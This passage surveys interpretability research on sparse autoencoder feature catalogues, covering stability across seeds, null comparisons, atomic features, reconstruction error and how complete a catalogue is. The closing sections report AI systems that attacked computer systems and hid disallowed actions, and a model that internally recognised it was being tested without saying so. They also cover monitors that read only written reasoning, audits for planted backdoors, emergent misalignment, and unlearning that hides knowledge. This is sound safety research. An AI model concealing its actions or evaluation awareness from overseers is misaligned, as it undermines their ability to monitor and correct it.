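Here p(v) is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token v, measured on the texts that activate the latent most. A latent that responds only to "cat" has an entropy H of 0, and one that responds equally to 100 tokens has an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6.

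| Network | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Often about as high | Usually lower |
| Trained, with noise in place of tokens | Near chance | High throughout |

High entropy alone proves little, because a latent that responds to tokens at random also has high entropy. Of the three, only the trained network has latents that respond to many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions.

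Retraining the dictionary also separates kinds that belong to the network from kinds that belong to the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply, although descriptions of latents could still get high detection scores. The share may have fallen because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary had 16,384 latents, so the latents could cover a different set of tokens in each run.

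### Choosing a null comparison

In a null comparison, researchers run the same analysis on a system that lacks what they claim to have found. Besides fully random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists networks in which only one block of layers is random, randomly rotated activations, and checkpoints from partway through training. Each suits a different claim. Researchers who claim that a middle layer builds a feature should randomise that layer and keep the trained token vectors. Those who claim that single neurons are special should rotate the activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did with GPT-2.

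Researchers surveying kinds of features have to repeat their whole procedure on a random network, including training the dictionary and writing the descriptions. Suppose coders who don't know which network is which put 10% of a trained network's latents and 9% of a random network's under "topics". The 10% is then hardly evidence of learned topic features. The researchers would also need several random networks, to see how much the 9% varies. Simon and Zou came close to this design when they shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated their comparison with biological concepts.

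A kind of feature that also appears in the random network can stay in the catalogue. The trained network may well use its single-token features, for example, and ablation can test whether it does. The null comparison shows only that their presence isn't a result of training.

### Matching features between networks

Researchers can directly compare the vectors of two latents only when both come from the same network, because coordinates have no common meaning across networks and may differ in number. To compare latents from different networks, they usually run both networks on the same texts and correlate the latents' activations.

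Peng and colleagues did this with two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Google's Gemini model produces 3,072 numbers per text and Nvidia's Nemotron model 4,096. Each had a dictionary of 131,072 latents. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000, or 21%. The shared features include mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetches, a genus of plants.

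Suppose one latent is active on 100 texts out of 100,000 and another is active on the same 100 and on 100 others, both always at strength 1. Their correlation is about √(100/200), or 0.71, so they count as a match at the stricter cutoff even though the second is active on twice as many texts. At the 0.5 cutoff, the second could be active on four times as many. But a feature split into three latents in one model and two in the other might produce no match at all. Both dictionaries also learned from the same 90 million texts, so some of the overlap may reflect the texts more than the models.

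Correlated activations don't guarantee the same function, either. In GPT-2, neurons that raise the score for year tokens are active in similar places to neurons that lower it, so matching by activation could pair neurons with opposite effects. A stricter standard would also compare the two units' effects.

Single neurons match poorly even between copies of one model. Only about 1.3% recur across copies of GPT-2 medium. Whole regions of activation space may match better. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Michael Lan and others found that the spaces spanned by dictionary features are similar across language models.

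In image networks, most of the evidence is about families of features that researchers recognised by eye, such as the edge detectors in first layers. Several versions of CLIP have neurons for regions of the world, but in some of them Britain falls under a neuron for Europe. Simple visual features allow a better test than text does, because a researcher can draw a curve with a known angle and show it to any network. Gorton used such drawings to match latents with InceptionV1's curve neurons, and the same drawings would also work for matching features between two different networks.

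### Stable kinds with unstable members

The region neurons suggest that a kind of feature can recur even if the individual features differ. Suppose two dictionaries of 1,000 latents each contain 300 latents for code, but only 100 of these match. Most of the code latents in one dictionary would then have no match in the other, yet 30% of the latents in both would respond to code.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by effect in five copies of GPT-2 medium. The copies shared few neurons but had nearly the same mix of prediction, suppression and partition neurons at each depth. Similarly, when Cammarata's team made one layer of the image network InceptionV1 much smaller and retrained the network, a single neuron for curves replaced ten curve detectors.

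For latents, the figures from Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to an answer. They compared 1,020 unstable latents with 6,547 stable ones, all with good descriptions. The word "substring" appears in the descriptions of 38.9% of the unstable latents and 11.3% of the stable ones, or about 400 and 740 latents, so roughly a third of these spelling latents were unstable. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, or about 40 and 2,100 latents, so only 2% of these were unstable.

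Stability therefore differs greatly between kinds. Spelling fragments probably appear as a kind in every dictionary, though some of the latents in that kind differ each time. The directions of the latents give some support for this, since a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary did about as well on another. But the descriptions came from a single dictionary, and a keyword is a crude substitute for a coded kind.

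A direct test would be to train several dictionaries with different random seeds, draw a random sample of latents from each, and have coders sort the latents by kind without knowing which dictionary each came from. With 1,000 latents sampled from each dictionary and a kind that covers 30% of them, sampling alone would typically make two dictionaries differ by about two percentage points. A much larger difference would mean that the mix of kinds depends on the seed.

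Even if the mix of kinds were identical across seeds, it could come from the method, because every run uses the same sparsity penalty and the same sort of text. Wang and colleagues doubled the share of high-level latents by training on averaged passages. The proportions of kinds thus depend on the method, so a catalogue should report them for more than one method.

### The theory of atomic features

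Peng and colleagues think the instability has been exaggerated. They assume that a network has a fixed set of M basic directions, which they call atoms, and that it represents any text x as a sum of at most K of them:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

They prove that if the atoms occur in all combinations, no smaller dictionary can describe every text exactly without sometimes using at least 2K items. In one of their examples, a person always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". This gives the person a reason to keep separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

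Real dictionaries are much smaller than M. The theory says that they should still recover the most common atoms. An atom that occurs in a fraction p of texts appears in a dictionary of size m if

p ≥ C × (combined frequency of all atoms after the m most common)

where C is some constant. This would reconcile the theory with the seed experiments. Common atoms would turn up in every run, while rare ones near the limit of the dictionary could vary, and stable latents are indeed active more often than unstable ones. Three predictions follow: features in small dictionaries should persist in all larger ones, dictionaries trained on different texts should share features, and large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.

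Roughly 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 persisted at every larger size, which supports the first prediction. The proof guarantees far fewer. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows like √m, which for m = 4,096 means 64 times an unknown constant. Something other than what the proof describes may therefore be responsible for part of the result.

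To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five different selections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in another dictionary, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. That baseline is easy to beat because its directions must all be perpendicular, so changing one forces others to change, and an untrained embedding model would have been harder to beat.

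The third prediction is the most surprising, given what Chanin and colleagues found about absorption. In a Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for words that start with "a" covered 96% of those that start with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it covered only 24%, because a separate latent covered most of them instead. With 131,072, a general latent covered 95%, alongside a specific one. If the theory is right, the middle-sized dictionary had learned combinations of atoms, and the largest was large enough to learn the atoms themselves. But the drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest. So an overly strict sparsity setting may have caused the drop, and dictionary size may have mattered little.

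That makes the theory harder to refute, because someone can always blame a failed prediction on the wrong sparsity. All the tests also used embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

### Catalogues made for a purpose

Other researchers doubt that there is a single list to recover. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the point more formally by treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which depends on the questions it has to answer, the forms it may take, and the measure of error. Even when all three are fixed, several incompatible explanations can do equally well, and then we can't choose between them however much data we collect.

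The choice of training text also affects which features are found. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on a selection made as varied as possible. The varied selection gave better scores for automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. Someone who wants readable entries therefore has reason to train on different data from someone who wants to account for the model's predictions, and they would get different lists.

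The two views differ on what should happen as dictionaries grow. If there are atoms, the number of latents that recur across seeds should keep rising, even if their share falls. Gerasimov and colleagues report the share of stable latents at three sizes, from which one can work out the number:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 (45%) | 14,400 (44%) | 28,300 (43%) |
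| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 9,200 (56%) | 18,000 (55%) | 31,600 (48%) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 (51%) | 18,600 (57%) | 20,700 (32%) |

In GPT-2 and Gemma, the number of stable latents grows nearly as fast as the dictionary, which is hard to explain if each run divides the space arbitrarily. In Pythia, the number almost stops growing, and 47% of the latents in the largest dictionary are unstable. A defender of atoms could attribute this to the wrong sparsity for that dictionary size. Even stable latents might not be atoms, since every seed might learn the same "blue square" if doing so lowers the penalty. Recurrence across seeds can't settle this, and it would take interventions to show whether the network treats the colour and the shape separately.

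## Estimating what a catalogue misses, and how complete it has to be

In GPT-2, the number of latents that recur across training runs nearly doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size, so even the largest dictionary tested probably missed features that a larger one would find. Some features appear too rarely in the text for a dictionary to learn them, and much of the dictionary may be latents that never activate. Part of the network's activations may not be a sum of a few directions, in which case a larger dictionary wouldn't help.

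### Rare concepts

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. One of them contained the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The researchers checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a latent of their own, and found that this depended predictably on how often the concept occurred in the training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below

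1 / (number of latents that ever activate)

In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million active latents. So a concept had to occur at least roughly once in 12 million tokens to get a latent. A dictionary would need about a billion active latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, or almost 3 billion in total if 65% again stayed inactive.

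Some of those inactive latents may work. A latent that activates on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million. The choice of text also matters, since most of the latents that Paulo and colleagues found inactive on one collection were active on another.

A missing latent also doesn't mean the network lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The dictionary might still rebuild the activation for a borough without its own latent from broader ones, such as one for London and one for local government, but nobody would find that borough by looking through the list of latents.

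The four groups tested consist of things with names, so one can estimate how common each thing is by counting words. It's much harder to count how often texts involve an intention to mislead, so the rule is hard to apply to many of the concepts safety researchers most want to find.

A cataloguer who cares about one rare subject can train the dictionary on text that contains more of it. This is called oversampling, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a 2024 investigation of it. If the frequency rule holds, making a subject 100 times as common in the training text should let a dictionary of the same size cover concepts within that subject that are 100 times as rare in ordinary text. The dictionary would then have fewer latents for everything else.

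### What dictionaries fail to rebuild

Larger dictionaries rebuild activations more accurately, but the error seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation x itself:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

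Here x̂ is the reconstruction and r is the part of the error that the matrix B can't predict. If a dictionary merely lacks some directions, Bx should account for most of the error. Suppose x is (3, 2) and the dictionary has a latent for the first axis but none for the second. The reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2). A matrix that erases the first coordinate of x and keeps the second gives exactly this error, so r is zero.

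In real dictionaries, Bx accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. Scaling doesn't fully explain this, although the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short. If it did, Bx would have pointed in almost the same direction as x, but its cosine similarity to x was only about 0.5.

With a fixed number of active latents per token, r stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. Nearly all the improvement from extra latents came from a smaller Bx. In some other layers, r also shrank a little. So continuing to enlarge the dictionary will reveal more features but may never account for r.

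To see whether r contained ordinary features, Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary trained on r left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for Bx, and descriptions of its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. These gaps are small, so r may well contain some ordinary features. A slower and better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total error but hardly changed r. Adding r back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so r isn't harmless noise.

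The same study found that large dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. A cataloguer can therefore run a small dictionary first to find the texts that a planned larger one will handle badly.

How much the remainder matters depends on how one measures it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, measured the damage in training computation. Inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers often make the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 even though it is much worse. Neel Nanda agreed that the loss matters but replied that converting it into computation is difficult because it requires the right curve relating the two.

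Some gaps come from analysing activations one token at a time, as Wang and colleagues found with averaged passages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports similar preliminary experiments with activations averaged over a whole conversational turn. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answers 95. The most active latents in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while those in the dictionary for averaged activations concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

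A judge model chose the averaged latents over the ordinary ones 77% of the time when asked which set described a turn more completely. But it picked out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time using the averaged latents, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones, which often record specific words. A catalogue built from either dictionary alone would therefore miss things the other contains.

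### Two estimates from samples

Researchers can also estimate gaps statistically. The two calculations below are illustrations with invented numbers.

Suppose coders sort 300 latents, drawn at random from a list of 16 million, and none of them is of a certain kind. If a fraction p of the list is of that kind, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the kind made up 1% of the list, the chance of finding none in 300 latents would be about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the kind makes up at most about 3/300, or 1%, of the list, which could still be 160,000 latents. To bring the limit down to 1,000, the coders would have to sort about 48,000 latents without finding one. These limits assume that the coders would recognise every latent of this kind. If they recognise only half, the limit after 300 latents doubles to 320,000.

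This sample can't reveal anything about features that have no latent. To estimate how many of those there are, one could borrow a method that biologists use to count fish, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch more and see what share are marked. Suppose two dictionaries of 10,000 latents have 3,000 in common. The second dictionary contains 30% of the latents in the first, so if it also contains 30% of all the features, the total is

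10,000 × 10,000 / 3,000 ≈ 33,000

The formula assumes that the two catches are independent and that every fish is equally easy to catch. Dictionaries break both assumptions because they all tend to learn the common features. Suppose a network has 2,000 common features that every dictionary finds, and 64,000 rare ones that each have a one-in-eight chance of being in any given dictionary. Each dictionary then has 2,000 + 8,000 = 10,000 latents, and two dictionaries share 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. The formula still gives 33,000, but the network has 66,000 features.

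Feature splitting can make the estimate too high instead. Suppose 3,000 latents in each dictionary each represent one whole feature, while the other 7,000 divide 700 more features into ten pieces each. If the two dictionaries divide those features at different points, none of the pieces match. Both dictionaries cover the same 3,700 features, but the formula again gives 33,000.

We can try the formula on the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained. Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each shared about 75% of their latents on average, so the formula gives a total of about 22,000. Yet dictionaries of 65,536 latents for the same layer contained about 28,300 latents that recurred in almost every run. Perhaps the smaller dictionaries all missed the same rare features, or perhaps the larger ones split features that the smaller ones had kept whole. We can't tell which from the overlap,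 so the estimated total isn't very reliable.

### Whether to aim for a full account

How complete a catalogue has to be depends on the claim it needs to support. One good entry can show that a model represents something, but showing that a model has *no* feature for deceiving its users would require a complete list. In 2022, Elhage, Olah and their colleagues gave this as a reason for listing every feature, hoping that such a list would help to rule out dangerous kinds of computation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly described the goal as an accurate MRI that would fully reveal how a model works.

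Cammarata thinks this goal is closer than most researchers believed, because people can read most neurons directly. He favours studying the network's own neurons and circuits and testing explanations quickly, with AI agents running many of the experiments. He contrasts this with starting from a list of hypothesised features and designing ever more sophisticated methods to extract them all. He says his retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

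A catalogue can list every MLP neuron in a model and still leave some of their behavior unexplained. Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B left 2–4% of neuron poles unexplained. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and an auditor has no reason to assume they are harmless.

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has full explanation as its main goal. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up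 disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out why.

An investigator usually wants to know what was going on inside the model at a particular moment, which doesn't require a list of everything the model can represent. Tools that translate activations into text suit this purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output didn't mention this, and confirmed the findings with independent methods. Anthropic now bases production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

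A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named as an influential example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations.

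These decisions are good evidence about which methods are useful now, but weaker evidence that researchers will never reach a full account, since Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Neither team's new tools could show that a model has no feature for deception, so people who want that assurance still have a reason to pursue a complete catalogue.

### What a partial catalogue can already do

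Shone and Dunlap tested how useful neurons are for safety work on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples, based on the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and the words that their output vectors tend to make the model say later. Shone and Dunlap found these words with the J-lens, the method behind the J-space. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes an improved J-lens that discards noisy data and shows a model's intermediate reasoning steps more reliably.

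The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore probably the better choice for a known harm with many examples, while the neurons are more attractive for a new harm that nobody has labelled. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons' output vectors to steer models, which worked about as well as trained methods. Detection and steering need only a few suitable entries, so gaps elsewhere in the catalogue matter little for these uses.

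They also looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had three types of planted problem. Some had backdoors, which produce a behaviour only when a trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning mostly seems to reuse functions that neurons already had, so descriptions from the original model remain useful.

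This setting favours a partial catalogue because the auditor can start with the neurons that changed most. A behaviour that arose during the original training would be harder to find, because there would be no earlier model to compare against.

The researchers also examined models that other people had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low test score may not mean that the knowledge is gone. Where the forgetting extended beyond the training text, it seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, with certain inputs triggering the poor answers. A few neurons can be enough to expose such a mechanism. Proving that a model has forgotten something is much harder, because the knowledge could survive in parts of the network that nobody has catalogued.
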